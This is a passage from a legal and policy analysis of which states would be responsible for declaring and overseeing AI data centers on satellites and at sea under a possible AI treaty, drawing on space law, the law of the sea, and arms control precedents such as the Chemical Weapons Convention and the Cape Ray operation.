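China's 2002 interim measures on civil launch permits apply to every non-military launch from Chinese territory. They also apply to launches abroad if a Chinese person or company owns the spacecraft or will take ownership of it in orbit. The applicant must file nine months before the planned launch month, and the permit holder must carry liability insurance.

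Under the clause on delivery in orbit, a Chinese AI company would need a permit even if a foreign manufacturer owned the data center at launch and handed it over afterward. But the permit is for the launch, so the measures don't clearly require a new permit if the company buys a second-hand satellite already in orbit.

China's 2001 registration measures cover objects launched from China, and objects launched elsewhere if China is a launching state. The owner must register a satellite within 60 days after it reaches orbit. If a foreign owner launches from China, the Chinese company that provides the launch service files the domestic registration. Major changes, such as a new orbit or the end of operations, start another 60-day filing period.

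China's national register records each space object's owner and basic characteristics, so it should be more informative than the UN's. The 2001 measures don't mention computing, but the authorities could interpret "basic characteristics" to include the number and type of AI chips.

China, like the United States, has a separate authority for radio frequencies, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Neither country's space rules provide for a regulator to check what an AI satellite is computing.

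The Chinese government may know which models run on the Three-Body constellation's satellites, and officials could probably find out by asking. The provincial government helped found Zhejiang Lab, the research institute that leads the constellation. Foreign governments have no such access, and the UN register wouldn't provide this information.

### Is there a legal vacuum?

Some writers think these rules have almost no effect. Vishal Sharma argues in *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (JURIST, 2026) that computers in orbit could become "Legal Ghost Ships", out of reach of audits and subpoenas. A court can't seize a server in orbit, and a regulator can't inspect one in person. Sharma also points out that the state with jurisdiction over the satellite has no treaty duty to enforce another country's privacy laws.

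Part of the argument rests on Sharma's mistaken claim that Article VI puts a satellite under the supervision of its launching state. The article assigns this duty to the "appropriate" state. The difference matters most when a satellite is launched abroad or sold, because a rule based on the launching state would work worst in those cases. Sharma also accepts that the United States would have jurisdiction and control over SpaceX's satellites, which makes it hard to argue that there is a vacuum.

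Von der Dunk argues nearly the opposite, that states are "uniquely, directly, and comprehensively responsible" for private activities in space and have legal authority over the people who run the satellites. On this view, distance matters much less than it seems, because the company, its staff and its bank accounts are all on Earth.

The case of Swarm Technologies supports him. In January 2018 the American startup launched four small satellites on an Indian rocket without the FCC's permission. The FCC couldn't bring them back, but it penalized the company, which agreed to pay $900,000.

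A government can influence a satellite operator even if it has no role under space law. In 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court ordered internet providers to block the social network X. Starlink, whose Brazilian bank accounts the court had already frozen, initially refused but complied within days. Brazil hadn't launched or registered the satellites, but Starlink had customers and money there.

Sharma's claim that orbital AI systems would be immune to national "kill-switches" is therefore too strong. The United States could order SpaceX to turn off a Starmind satellite, and SpaceX could do so from the ground. Other countries could pressure the company if it did business with them. These measures work less well against an operator that has no foreign customers and a government that protects it, but the same is true of a data center on that government's land.

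Sharma's argument about audits is stronger. Article VI requires "continuing supervision" without specifying what the state must check. A government can meet a modest reading of it by regulating frequencies and debris, and still know nothing about the AI models on board. Von der Dunk has a related worry that large private operators may now understand space technology better than governments do, contrary to what the treaty's drafters assumed. The gap could be wider with AI, because a space regulator would need to understand the computing as well as the spacecraft.

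The law usually identifies at least one responsible state, and two or more in the harder cases. It doesn't require those states to collect the information they would have to declare under an AI treaty, so the United States would first have to ask SpaceX for information about Starmind's chips.

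## Which state answers for a data center at sea

The coastal state answers for most data centers at sea. It is sovereign over its harbors and territorial sea, and farther out it still has authority over most structures that stay in one place. The flag state answers for a ship outside foreign ports and coastal waters. The difficult cases are floating platforms that may or may not count as ships, and structures far from land that fly no flag.

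The rules come from the Convention on the Law of the Sea (United Nations, 1982), which has about 170 parties, not including the United States. Krishnamurthy, in *Anchoring Digital Sovereignty*, describes a sliding scale on which a coastal state's rights weaken with distance from the shore.

### Harbors and the territorial sea

Under Article 2, a coastal state's sovereignty over its territorial sea includes the seabed below and the air above. States measure this zone from a baseline, which normally follows the low-water line. Waters on the landward side of the baseline, including harbors and river mouths, are internal waters, where the state has the same authority as on land.

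A state with a fringe of islands can draw its baseline from island to island, and China has done so off Shanghai. Sutton's *Offshore Data Centre* locates HiCloud's data center in shallow water. The site is well inside the baseline, so it is probably in China's internal waters rather than its territorial sea, though China is sovereign in both.

Foreign ships have no general right to enter internal waters, but under Articles 17 to 19 they may pass through the territorial sea if they keep moving and do no harm. Article 21 lists the subjects on which a coastal state can make rules for passing ships, including navigation, fishing, pollution and customs, but not computing. If a Liberian ship passed through with AI chips running on board, the coastal state would therefore have trouble justifying a demand for an inventory of them. If the ship anchored in the territorial sea to run the chips, it would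 no longer be passing through, and the coastal state could apply its own law.

### Is a data center an "economic" installation?

In the exclusive economic zone, Article 56 gives the coastal state rights over fish, minerals and energy. It also gives it jurisdiction over artificial islands, installations and structures, and Article 60 specifies which ones. The coastal state has the exclusive right to build, authorize and regulate:

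- artificial islands
- installations and structures for the purposes in Article 56 "and other economic purposes"
- installations and structures that may interfere with its rights in the zone

It also has exclusive jurisdiction over all of these, and can apply its customs, tax, health, safety and immigration laws there.

Data centers have no tie to fishing, and many have none to minerals or energy production. Whether the coastal state controls such a platform therefore depends mostly on the words "other economic purposes", which the Convention doesn't define.

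On an ordinary reading, those words cover a data center, because a company that sells computing does so to make money. The phrase also follows a reference to Article 56, which already includes fish, minerals and energy, so it must add something to them. Article 56 alone covers some designs. It expressly includes producing energy from water, currents and winds, which is how Panthalassa and Aikido plan to power their chips.

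The contrary argument is that coastal states received these rights to manage the zone's resources, and that elsewhere in Article 56 "economic" activity means exploiting the zone itself. A data center that runs on gas or on power from shore uses only space and cold water there. If any profitable activity counted as "economic", a coastal state could turn its limited rights into something close to sovereignty.

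Guinea tried something similar before the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), which hears disputes under the Convention. *M/V “Saiga” (No. 2)* (1999) concerned a tanker that sold fuel to fishing boats off West Africa. Guinea had applied its customs law to the tanker in the economic zone, and defended this by citing its "public interest" in the tax revenue it was losing. The judges rejected this defense because it would let a coastal state prohibit anything it chose to describe as harmful to its economy.

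But the Saiga was a ship, and in the same judgment ITLOS confirmed that a coastal state may apply its customs laws to installations in the zone. The case therefore considerably helps a company that keeps its data center moving, but is of little help to a company that wants to anchor one off a foreign coast.

For a commercial data center that stays in place, the coastal state has the better argument. Its argument is weaker for a military computing platform or a government laboratory, because neither sells anything. States have disagreed about such structures for decades. When they ratified the convention, Brazil declared that a coastal state must authorize every installation in its zone, whatever the purpose, while Italy declared that the coastal state's right to authorize installations covers only the categories in Article 60. Even on Italy's view, a military platform would need the coastal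 state's consent if it could interfere with fishing. It would also need consent if it stood on an artificial island, because Article 60 covers artificial islands whatever their purpose.

Coastal states may act before the legal question is settled. In 2019 an American and his Thai partner lived briefly in a small floating cabin about 12 nautical miles off Phuket, Thailand. A company had built it to promote life at sea, and it had no obvious economic purpose. The Thai navy took the cabin apart and brought it ashore, and the authorities accused the couple of threatening Thailand's sovereignty. If the cabin was beyond the 12-mile limit, as its builders maintained, the accusation had a weak legal basis, since a state isn't sovereign in its economic zone. But nobody stopped the navy, and a coastal state could treat an uninvited data center the same way.

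When the Convention gives the right to neither side, Article 59 calls for a solution based on equity and the importance of the interests involved. Two governments could negotiate on that basis, but they couldn't tell from it in advance which one has to declare the platform.

### The continental shelf, the deep seabed and the high seas

Separate rules apply to a data center on the seabed. The seabed beyond a coastal state's territorial sea is its continental shelf, and the state has rights over it out to at least 200 nautical miles. Where the edge of the continent lies farther out, Article 76 lets the shelf extend up to 350 miles, or up to 100 miles past the line where the water is 2,500 meters deep. Article 80 applies the Article 60 rules on installations to the whole shelf.

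As a result, two data centers at the same spot on the map can fall under different states. Suppose a coastal state's shelf extends 300 miles from shore. At 250 miles, a capsule on the bottom is under that state's jurisdiction. A barge floating above it is on the high seas, because rights over the shelf don't change the legal status of the water above (Article 78). A floating platform anchored in the shelf could plausibly be treated like the capsule or like the barge.

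Under Article 79, any state may lay cables across the continental shelf, but the coastal state can set conditions for cables that come ashore. Large offshore data centers need a cable for power and data, so a coastal state usually has to agree to the connection, even if the data center is outside that state's zone.

Beyond every state's continental shelf is the deep seabed, defined as "the Area" in Article 1 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Under Article 137, no state may claim it. The International Seabed Authority regulates mining there, but its mandate covers minerals, which a data center doesn't extract. A company could apparently place a data center on the deep ocean floor without asking any international body or coastal state. Nobody is likely to try this soon, because the water there is often around four kilometers deep, more than 100 times as deep as at Microsoft's Natick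 site.

The high seas are open to all states. The freedoms in Article 87 include navigation and building artificial islands and other installations that international law permits. No rule of international law prohibits a data center as such, so a government can authorize one on a platform in the middle of the Pacific, although it must show "due regard" for other users of the sea. Article 89 prevents any state from claiming part of the high seas, so the government doesn't acquire the water around the platform.

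### What a flag decides

Article 91 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets each state set its own conditions for registering ships. It also requires a "genuine link" between the state and the ship but does not define the term. Article 92 places a ship on the high seas under the exclusive jurisdiction of its flag state, with few exceptions. The same rule applies in exclusive economic zones as far as it is compatible with the coastal state's rights.

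In return, Article 94 requires the flag state to keep a register of its ships and effectively exercise "jurisdiction and control in administrative, technical and social matters" over them. A flag state that wanted to count the AI chips on a ship could reasonably call that a technical matter.

The flag state's authority covers what is on board. The Saiga had a Cypriot owner, a Scottish manager, a Swiss charterer and a Ukrainian crew, and flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. ITLOS treated the ship, everything on it and everyone involved in its operation as a single unit linked to the flag state. If a French company put a container of servers on a Liberian-flagged ship, Liberia would have jurisdiction over the servers. Jurisdiction is less simple for a server hosted on another country's satellite.

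Government ships have even more protection. Article 96 makes a ship used only for noncommercial government service completely immune from every other state's jurisdiction on the high seas. A navy or a national laboratory could put a data center on such a ship, and only its own government could demand to know what was aboard.

Guinea also argued in the Saiga case that it didn't have to recognize the ship's flag, because Saint Vincent had no jurisdiction over the owner or operator and so had no genuine link with the ship. That rule would suit the members of an AI treaty, who could then disregard a flag of convenience and deal with the company that owns or operates the barge.

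ITLOS rejected the argument, partly because of the rule's history. In 1956 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, had proposed the genuine link as a condition for other states to recognize a ship's nationality. Governments dropped that condition two years later. The judges concluded that the genuine link requirement is meant to make flag states perform their duties, and gives other states no grounds to challenge a registration. If a flag state neglects a ship, another state can report this under Article 94, and the flag state must investigate, but the other state can't refuse to recognize the flag.

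Guinea-Bissau later raised the same objection to a Panamanian tanker, the *Virginia G*, pointing out that neither the owner nor the crew came from Panama. ITLOS rejected the objection again in 2014, this time explaining the genuine link as the flag state's effective control of a ship after registration. On that reading, a state can register a data barge with which it has no prior connection, as long as it supervises the barge afterward.

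These rulings have critics. *A Unified Understanding of Ship Nationality in Peace and War* rejects the tribunal's interpretation outright. In *From 'Flags of Convenience' to 'Flags of Deceit'*, Cavalcanti de Mello Filho (2025) argues more narrowly that other states can't cancel a registration but may refuse to recognize the flag state's exclusive jurisdiction if that state is plainly unwilling to control its ships. He has in mind states that knowingly shelter the "shadow fleet", about 600 mostly old tankers that often carry sanctioned oil.

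His argument would be harder to use against a barge full of chips. A flag state outside the AI treaty has no duty to count the chips, so not counting them doesn't show that it neglects its duties at sea.

### Can another state's law apply on board?

International lawyers distinguish the power to make rules from the power to enforce them. A state that orders a foreign ship to declare its chips is making a rule, even if it never sends anyone aboard to enforce it. The main ruling on whether a state may do this is ITLOS's *M/V "Norstar"* (2019).

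The Norstar was a Panamanian tanker that sold fuel to yachts on the high seas. The fuel came from Italy free of tax, and Italian prosecutors considered the business smuggling and tax fraud. At their request, Spain seized the ship in the port of Palma de Mallorca. Italy argued that it hadn't interfered with freedom of navigation, because the ship was in port.

The tribunal ruled against Italy by 15 votes to 7. The judges held that a state breaches the freedom of navigation if it extends its criminal and customs laws to lawful activities of foreign ships on the high seas, even if it never enforces those laws there.

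Read literally, this rule could be a problem for a broad AI treaty. MIRI's draft would probably require the United States to make an American company report a training run on a Panamanian ship. Panama could then object that the United States was applying its law to lawful activity on a foreign ship.

The objection would probably fail. The duty to report would fall on a company on land, and ITLOS said it did not question Italy's right to prosecute crimes committed on Italian territory. The Convention also expects states to regulate their own nationals at sea in some cases. Article 117, for example, requires them to take conservation measures for nationals who fish on the high seas. Finally, the ruling makes an exception for rules that another treaty justifies, so Panama couldn't object to a reporting duty if it had joined the AI treaty.

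The ruling may not last in its present form either. EJIL: Talk!'s *Delineating the Exclusivity of Flag State Jurisdiction on the High Seas* says it supports quite an expansive view of the flag state's rights. In *Might contain traces of Lotus*, Csernus criticizes the judges for relying heavily on a 1927 case. Sugiura (2026) notes in *A Reappraisal of the ITLOS Judgment in The M/V “Norstar” Case* that many scholars have found the reasoning sparse.

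### Open registries and their inspectors

Shipowners are free to choose a flag, and many choose a foreign one. At the start of 2026, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026), ships on Liberia's register could carry 447 million tons, those on Panama's 350 million and those on the Marshall Islands' 318 million. Together, these three small countries had about 45% of the world total of 2.5 billion tons. The largest shipowners are in Greece, China and Japan.

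Estimates for open registries as a whole depend on which ones are included. ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* counts the ten largest, while Cavalcanti de Mello Filho puts the total at more than 70%.

Open registries can oversee their ships carefully. The International Chamber of Shipping, an industry association, rates flag states on 19 criteria. The five largest open registries each had at most one negative mark in its latest table, according to MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026). Cavalcanti de Mello Filho explains that small states can manage this by keeping offices in a few shipping centers, having private classification societies inspect the ships, and removing substandard ships from the register. Private companies based in Virginia run the Liberian and Marshall Islands registries, so American officials with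 questions about a data barge registered in either country would at least know which company to contact.

But none of this supervision is about computing. Under Article 94, a flag state must ensure safety at sea through rules on construction, equipment, seaworthiness, crews and preventing collisions. Inspectors check things like the hull, engines, fire protection and lifeboats. They have no duty to find out what the electrical equipment on board is for.

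Classification societies could still estimate how much computing a data barge can hold, because they would review its power supply and cooling. Bureau Veritas, a French classification society, has given approval in principle to a 30-megawatt design from the Singaporean company Seatrium, Offshore reports. The barge has no engine and would carry six computing modules of 5 megawatts each. That is enough power for about 30,000 H100-equivalents at one kilowatt each. The flag state would only have to ask the classification society for such an estimate.

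Some platforms may be exempt from even the ordinary inspections. SOLAS, the main safety convention for ships, generally exempts cargo ships below 500 gross tons and ships without mechanical propulsion. The second exemption covers towed barges and might also cover Panthalassa's wave-driven nodes.

Article 94 also requires a qualified master and officers, and the nodes won't have any aboard. Halog and Margat argue in *Exercising Flag State Jurisdiction over Land-Based Remote Operation Centres* that when a ship is operated from a control center on land, the flag state has to exercise jurisdiction over the center as well to meet its duties. If Liberia registered a node steered by staff in Oregon, it would need American cooperation to exercise that jurisdiction properly.

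A company that wanted to hide its chips would probably avoid the big registries. Some of these have removed or refused to register shadow-fleet tankers at the request of governments that impose sanctions. The tankers' owners then turned to less established flags or forged their registrations. In April 2026 the legal committee of the International Maritime Organization, the UN shipping agency, adopted the first global guidelines on ship registration. CNSS's *Cracking Down on Maritime Fraud and Flag Abuse!* (2026) reports that they call for more transparency and better checks on applicants. The guidelines are not mandatory, according to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025), which described them while they were still in preparation.

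The Convention does little to stop an owner from changing flags. Article 92 forbids a change during a voyage or in a port of call, except when the ownership or the registry really changes. An owner who wants a new flag intends a real change of registry, so the exception removes most of the ban.

### Ship or installation?

The Convention has different rules for ships and installations but defines neither. Other treaties define a ship for their own purposes, and their definitions differ. The main pollution convention, MARPOL, counts fixed and floating platforms as ships. A 1988 convention on violence at sea covers any vessel that isn't permanently attached to the seabed. A 1986 convention on ship registration, which never entered into force, covers only self-propelled vessels that transport goods or passengers in international trade. A Panthalassa node would be a ship under MARPOL and the 1988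 convention, but probably not under the 1986 convention.

National courts have their own tests for what counts as a vessel. In *Lozman v. City of Riviera Beach* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that a floating home with no engine was not a "vessel" under American law, because a reasonable observer wouldn't think it was designed to carry people or things over water. A data barge designed to sit at a pier for 20 years could fail the same test.

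McDonough Monroy, a maritime law researcher at Ghent University, thinks a computing barge is arguably a ship if it can navigate, alone or with the help of other vessels. This test seems too broad, since tugs can move almost anything that floats, including an oil rig.

A better guide is what the platform is doing at the time. Coastal states already regulate floating oil-production vessels as installations while the vessels are pumping oil, even if they fly a foreign flag, and as ships when they leave for another field. This approach gives the following results for a commercial data center with a foreign owner.

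| Platform | Likely status | Jurisdiction 100 nautical miles out | Jurisdiction 300 nautical miles out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing ship under way | Ship | Flag state | Flag state |
| The same ship, moored for years | Installation while moored | Coastal state | Flag state, or the coastal state if its shelf extends that far |
| Barge under tow | Ship | Flag state | Flag state |
| Node that drifts or steers itself | Probably a ship | Flag state, but the coastal state has rights over wave energy | Flag state |
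| Platform on piles or capsule on the seabed | Installation | Coastal state | Coastal state if its shelf extends that far, otherwise unclear |

The free-floating node is the hardest to classify. Suppose an American-flagged node drifts from the American economic zone into Canada's. If it is a ship, it can navigate there freely, and the United States declares its chips. If it is an installation, it needs Canada's permission, and Canada has jurisdiction over it.

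Canada could object even if it accepted that the node was a ship. The node generates electricity from waves, and Article 56 reserves energy production in the zone to the coastal state. In the Virginia G case, ITLOS reasoned that a coastal state may regulate fuel sales to foreign fishing boats in its zone, because it has rights over the fish, but generally not fuel sales to other ships. By the same reasoning, Canada could forbid the node to generate power. It's less clear that Canada could demand a list of the chips that use the power.

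The International Court of Justice nearly had to decide whether a towed platform is a ship. In 1991 Finland sued Denmark over a planned bridge that would have been too low for oil rigs from Finnish shipyards to pass under, and argued that the rigs had the same right of passage as ships. The two countries settled before the court ruled on the point.

### Platforms with no flag

A ship without a nationality has very little protection. Under Article 110, a warship on the high seas may stop a ship if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that it is stateless. The warship's officers can check the papers and, if still suspicious, search the ship. Under Article 92, a ship that switches between two flags for convenience may also be treated as stateless. Otherwise, a warship may board a foreign ship only on another ground listed in Article 110, such as suspected piracy, or if a treaty allows it.

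States disagree about what the warship may do after the search. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho and McDonough Monroy think any state may enforce its laws against a stateless ship, and the United States acts on this view when it prosecutes the crews of stateless drug boats. Others argue that a state needs some further connection, such as its own citizens on board, because Article 110 provides only for a visit. Either way, the ship's owner has no flag state to protest on its behalf.

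Article 110 applies only to ships, and the Convention has far fewer rules for installations on the high seas. The drafters seem to have assumed that each installation would have a state. Article 109, on illegal radio broadcasts, lets an installation's "State of registry" prosecute the broadcasters. But the Convention doesn't require anyone to register an installation, and no article gives one state exclusive jurisdiction over it, as Article 92 does for ships.

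McDonough Monroy thinks jurisdiction belongs to the state that deploys the installation. This makes sense if a government built or authorized the installation. But he infers the rule from Articles 208 and 214, which cover pollution from structures under coastal states' jurisdiction, so the rule has weak support on the high seas.

If no government has registered or authorized the platform, nationality is the main remaining basis for jurisdiction. The home states of the owner, the operator and any people on board can each give orders to their own nationals. These states may disagree about who should declare the platform, and the Convention doesn't rank their claims. A foreign navy would have no clear right to board the platform to find out who owns it, though it's also unclear which state could complain if it did.

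### Can a platform become a state?

Some promoters of ocean settlements would rather form their own state than register under another state's flag. According to *Seasteads, Landgrabs and International Law*, Peter Thiel and the former Google employee Patri Friedman founded the Seasteading Institute in 2008. Thiel later led an investment round in Panthalassa.

Del Complex cited the Montevideo Convention of 1933 to support statehood for its fictional barges. Under that convention, a state needs a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to deal with other states. A platform doesn't meet the territory requirement. Article 121 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines an island as a naturally formed area of land above water at high tide. Under Article 60, artificial islands and installations don't count as islands and have no territorial sea. Article 89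 bars states from claiming sovereignty over the high seas around a platform.

In 1978, a German court in Cologne applied similar reasoning to Sealand, a fort on pillars. A man had asked it to confirm that he had lost his German citizenship by becoming a citizen of Sealand. The court ruled that a state's territory must be a natural part of the Earth's surface, which the fort isn't. It also found that the few people there didn't form a real community.

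Other governments have relied on force or injunctions. An Italian engineer declared a platform in the Adriatic independent in 1968, and the Italian navy blew it up the next year. In 1970 an American appeals court blocked two groups that wanted to build new countries on reefs off Florida. Both sites were outside the territorial waters of the time.

The owner of a data center at sea would make a legal mistake by declaring it a state. Other governments would treat it as a stateless ship or an unregistered installation, and any navy could stop and search a stateless ship. Registering the ship in a country such as Liberia would protect it far better.

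### The United States and other states outside the Convention

The United States helped negotiate the Convention but refused to sign it, mainly because of its rules on deep-sea mining. Turkey and Israel also stayed out. Their absence has a limited effect on data centers. In 1983 President Reagan announced that the United States would follow the Convention's rules on traditional uses of the ocean, such as navigation, and proclaimed an American economic zone. The United States is also a party to the 1958 Convention on the High Seas, which has very similar rules on flags, exclusive jurisdiction and the genuine link.

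Reagan's proclamation claimed jurisdiction over artificial islands and over installations "having economic purposes", but American legislation is narrower. The Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act extends federal law to installations attached to the seabed to explore for, develop or produce resources, including energy. It would probably cover a data center anchored 50 miles off Oregon that made its own power from the waves, but it might not cover one powered by a cable from the shore. International law would allow the United States to regulate the data center powered from shore, but Congress might have to pass a new law before an agency could order a foreign owner to report its chips.

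The United States also hasn't accepted the Convention's system for settling disputes. If the United States required an American company to declare the chips on a Panamanian ship, Panama could protest and cite the Norstar ruling, but it couldn't take the case to the tribunal without US consent.

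## How arms control treaties cover activities outside national territory

Neither space law nor the law of the sea requires a state to report how many AI chips are on a satellite or a barge, so an AI treaty would have to create that duty. Its drafters could borrow wording from arms control treaties, which have covered places outside national territory since the 1960s.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids each member to carry out nuclear tests "at any place under its jurisdiction or control", and names outer space and the high seas. The American government explained at the time that the phrase included dependent territories and land under military occupation. Diplomats put versions of the phrase into the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. They seem to have been thinking of colonies and armies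 rather than companies that can choose which state to register with.

### What the older wording would add

MIRI's draft would have states declare chip clusters "within their jurisdiction". Older treaties also use grounds other than jurisdiction, and each of these grounds would cover a case that MIRI's wording may miss.

| Treaty | Operative phrase | Example of what it would add |
| --- | --- | --- |
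| NPT, Article III | "under its control anywhere" | Computers that a government runs on a ship with a non-party's flag |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article I | "owns or possesses" | A government's server on a satellite that another state has registered |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VII | "undertaken anywhere by natural persons" | An engineer who does banned work on a foreign barge |
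| Seabed Treaty, Article III | "responsible for the activities" | A structure on the seabed whose owner nobody can identify |

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), members without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, the IAEA's checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. According to UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, safeguards apply to all peaceful nuclear activities on such a member's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control.

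Control matters when a state runs something in a place where another state has jurisdiction. Suppose a government laboratory rents a barge full of chips, and the barge flies the flag of a state that isn't party to the treaty. Under MIRI's wording, the laboratory's government could say it has nothing to declare because the flag state has jurisdiction. That would be very hard to argue under the NPT's wording, because the government's own staff would be running the machines.

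The phrase helps less with a private company's data center, because "its control" means the state's control. The United States could order an American company to switch off a data center on a barge, which could count as control. But few governments would accept that they control everything their companies do abroad.

The NPT also bars members from providing nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for it, to any state without nuclear weapons unless the material will be under safeguards. The rule applies even if the buyer has never joined the treaty. A similar rule for AI chips could cover the sale of an orbiting data center to a non-party if the seller was from a member state.

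The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to destroy the chemical weapons it owns or possesses, and any in a place under its "jurisdiction or control", according to the text reproduced by India's treaty authority, NACWC. Ownership is therefore a separate ground, but it has the same limit as control because it covers only what the state itself owns.

Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention covers private industry. VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures* explains that states must ensure toxic chemicals are used only for peaceful purposes on their territory and anywhere else under their jurisdiction or control, so they have to regulate chemical companies. Of these precedents, Article VI is the closest to the case of commercial data centers.

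Article VII requires a state to prohibit banned activities by law wherever it has jurisdiction, and not to permit them in places it controls without having jurisdiction. This distinction is sensible because an occupying army may not be able to pass laws for a town but can close a factory there.

States must also extend their criminal law to banned acts by their nationals anywhere in the world. If an AI treaty had this rule, an American who carried out a banned training run on a Liberian barge could face prosecution in the United States. But the rule applies only to "natural persons", meaning human beings, so it doesn't cover companies. It also requires states only to prosecute, so no state would have to declare the barge under it.

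Many governments have been slow to pass such laws. The OPCW, which runs the Chemical Weapons Convention, counted 131 members (68%) that had fully implemented the extraterritorial part by 2024, 27 years after the convention entered into force. An AI treaty that depended on similar laws could have large gaps for decades.

**The Seabed Treaty.** This 1971 treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from the ocean floor more than 12 nautical miles from shore. No state is sovereign there, so the drafters did not tie verification to territory. NTI's *Seabed Treaty* (1971) sets out the following procedure:

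1. Any member may observe another member's activities on the seabed, as long as it doesn't interfere with them.
2. If it has reasonable doubts about what it sees, it consults the state responsible.
3. If the doubts persist, it notifies the other members, and those concerned cooperate on further checks. These can include an inspection if they agree on one.
4. If nobody can tell which state is responsible, the doubting state asks the members in the region and any others. If that fails too, it may inspect the object itself, and must invite the members in the region to take part.
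5. If a serious question remains, it may refer the matter to the UN Security Council.

The Seabed Treaty's rule for unidentified objects would be useful in an AI treaty, for example if members found an unregistered computing platform on the high seas. Under the Seabed Treaty, an anonymous structure is easier to inspect than one with a known owner, because the owner's government has to agree to the inspection.

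The treaty doesn't require declarations, however, and it relies heavily on observation from outside. That may be enough to recognize a missile launcher, but a sealed capsule full of AI chips could look just like one full of ordinary servers.

### Syrian chemicals aboard the Cape Ray

In 2013 Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of American air strikes and declared about 1,300 metric tons of chemicals. Albania refused to host the destruction of the most dangerous ones, and the United States offered to destroy them at sea on a government cargo ship, the Cape Ray.

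In early July 2014, workers at the Italian port of Gioia Tauro moved Syrian chemicals from a Danish freighter onto a US ship. American military and civilian specialists then neutralized the chemicals in the Mediterranean (*75 Percent of Syria Chemical Materials Reported Destroyed*, 2014). They used two mobile units that the US Defense Department had developed (Horner, *Syrian Chemicals Destroyed on U.S. Ship*).

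The U.S. ship Cape Ray finished destroying Syrian chemical weapons on August 18, 2014. It had destroyed 581.5 metric tons of a sarin precursor and 19.8 metric tons of mustard agent, according to Pentagon figures in Alexander's *U.S. Ship Destroys Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2014). Together, that was almost half of what Syria had declared. The ship took the liquid waste to Finland and Germany for treatment. The U.S. Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which was involved in the operation, called it the first destruction of chemical weapons aboard a ship on the open sea in *The Cape Ray Signals Mission Complete* (2014).

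OPCW's *U.S. Completes Destruction of Sarin Precursors from Syria on the Cape Ray* (2014) reports that a team of international inspectors on board continuously monitored and verified the destruction of the chemicals in international waters.

By the convention's wording, both Syria and the United States were responsible. Syria had to destroy the weapons it owned, wherever they were. The United States possessed them once they were on the Cape Ray, which was also a place under its jurisdiction and control. Its duties included ensuring safety during the destruction, and the OPCW (2014) cited the convention's safety rule when it announced that its inspectors would stay aboard.

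The convention also forbids members to transfer chemical weapons to anyone, which could have made the plan illegal. The Security Council therefore authorized states, in Resolution 2118, to acquire, transport and destroy the Syrian weapons.

The Cape Ray is the best precedent for inspecting a data center on the high seas. Inspectors who live on a ship don't need to reach it within 12 hours of an airport, and a large computing barge with a crew could have cabins for them. (Panthalassa's nodes have no crew, so this wouldn't work there.)

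But this was a very easy case, because the United States owned the ship, invited the inspectors and wanted the world to see the result. If it had refused, no other state could have boarded the ship, because it was a government ship.

The inspectors on the ship could also confirm only that the chemicals Syria had handed over were destroyed. The OPCW spent the following decade trying to resolve gaps in Syria's original declaration.

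### Floating nuclear power plants

A reactor on a barge raises nearly the same question as a data center on a barge, and nuclear lawyers have worked on it longer. Bellona, a Norwegian environmental organization, thinks the legal problems of floating nuclear plants may be harder to solve than the technical ones.

Only one such plant is operating, in Russia's far northeast, but more could follow soon. In October 2026, Reuters' *Russia’s Rosatom says it is in advanced talks* (2026) reported that Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, was discussing projects with Egypt, Togo, Namibia and Tanzania. Rosatom would sell these countries the electricity and take the plants back to Russia for servicing and refueling.

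Suppose a Russian shipyard builds a floating nuclear power plant, Russia registers it as a ship, and a tug tows it to Egypt. The IAEA would carry out any safeguards, but it has a separate agreement with each state, so someone has to decide which agreement applies.

Fialkoff's book chapter *Floating Nuclear Power Plants, Nonproliferation Norms, and the Law of the Sea* (2026) reports an IAEA lawyer's explanation of the rules at a 2023 symposium. According to the lawyer, a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must inform the agency if it operates a floating plant in its territorial sea or in the contiguous zone, the next 12 nautical miles, and must provide information on the plant's design and nuclear material. Egypt would apparently have to do this for a plant moored in an Egyptian harbor.

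For a plant farther out, in the exclusive economic zone, the lawyer said it was "for the State to decide", taking the law of the sea into account. The coastal state and the flag state could easily decide differently, or each could decide that the plant was the other's responsibility. The IAEA has published no guidance on whether territory, jurisdiction or control takes priority for a floating plant.

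The NPT requires safeguards only for states without nuclear weapons, so they would be mandatory for a Russian plant if the coastal state was responsible for it, but not if Russia was. The supplier rule might close this gap, but Russia could argue that it had provided Egypt with electricity, not uranium. Similarly, the owner of an orbital data center could rent out all of its chips without selling the satellite.

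Fialkoff's chapter proposes that a plant fixed in place, whatever its flag, would count as an installation and be the coastal state's responsibility. If the plant was not fixed and was a ship, the flag state would be responsible. This matches how coastal states treat floating oil-production vessels, and it could work for data barges too. However, responsibility would change each time a tug moved the plant, so someone would have to report the change.

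A treaty's definitions can exclude facilities at sea. The Convention on Nuclear Safety covers only "land-based" power plants, which excludes floating ones. Safeguards agreements define a facility by what it is or contains, such as a reactor or any place where people customarily use more than a set amount of nuclear material, so a floating reactor counts without a special rule. MIRI's draft doesn't define "facility", and the safeguards approach would be a good model for a definition.

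The governments involved could also divide the duties by agreement, as the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, recommends for floating nuclear plants. According to Fialkoff's chapter, the IAEA's *Legal and Institutional Issues of Transportable Nuclear Power Plants* also discussed such agreements in 2013 but didn't address the overlap between flag states and coastal states. Fialkoff is concerned that a supplier and a host could use an agreement to move safeguards duties away from the host. A treaty could reduce that risk by naming a default state and letting governments add duties but not remove them.

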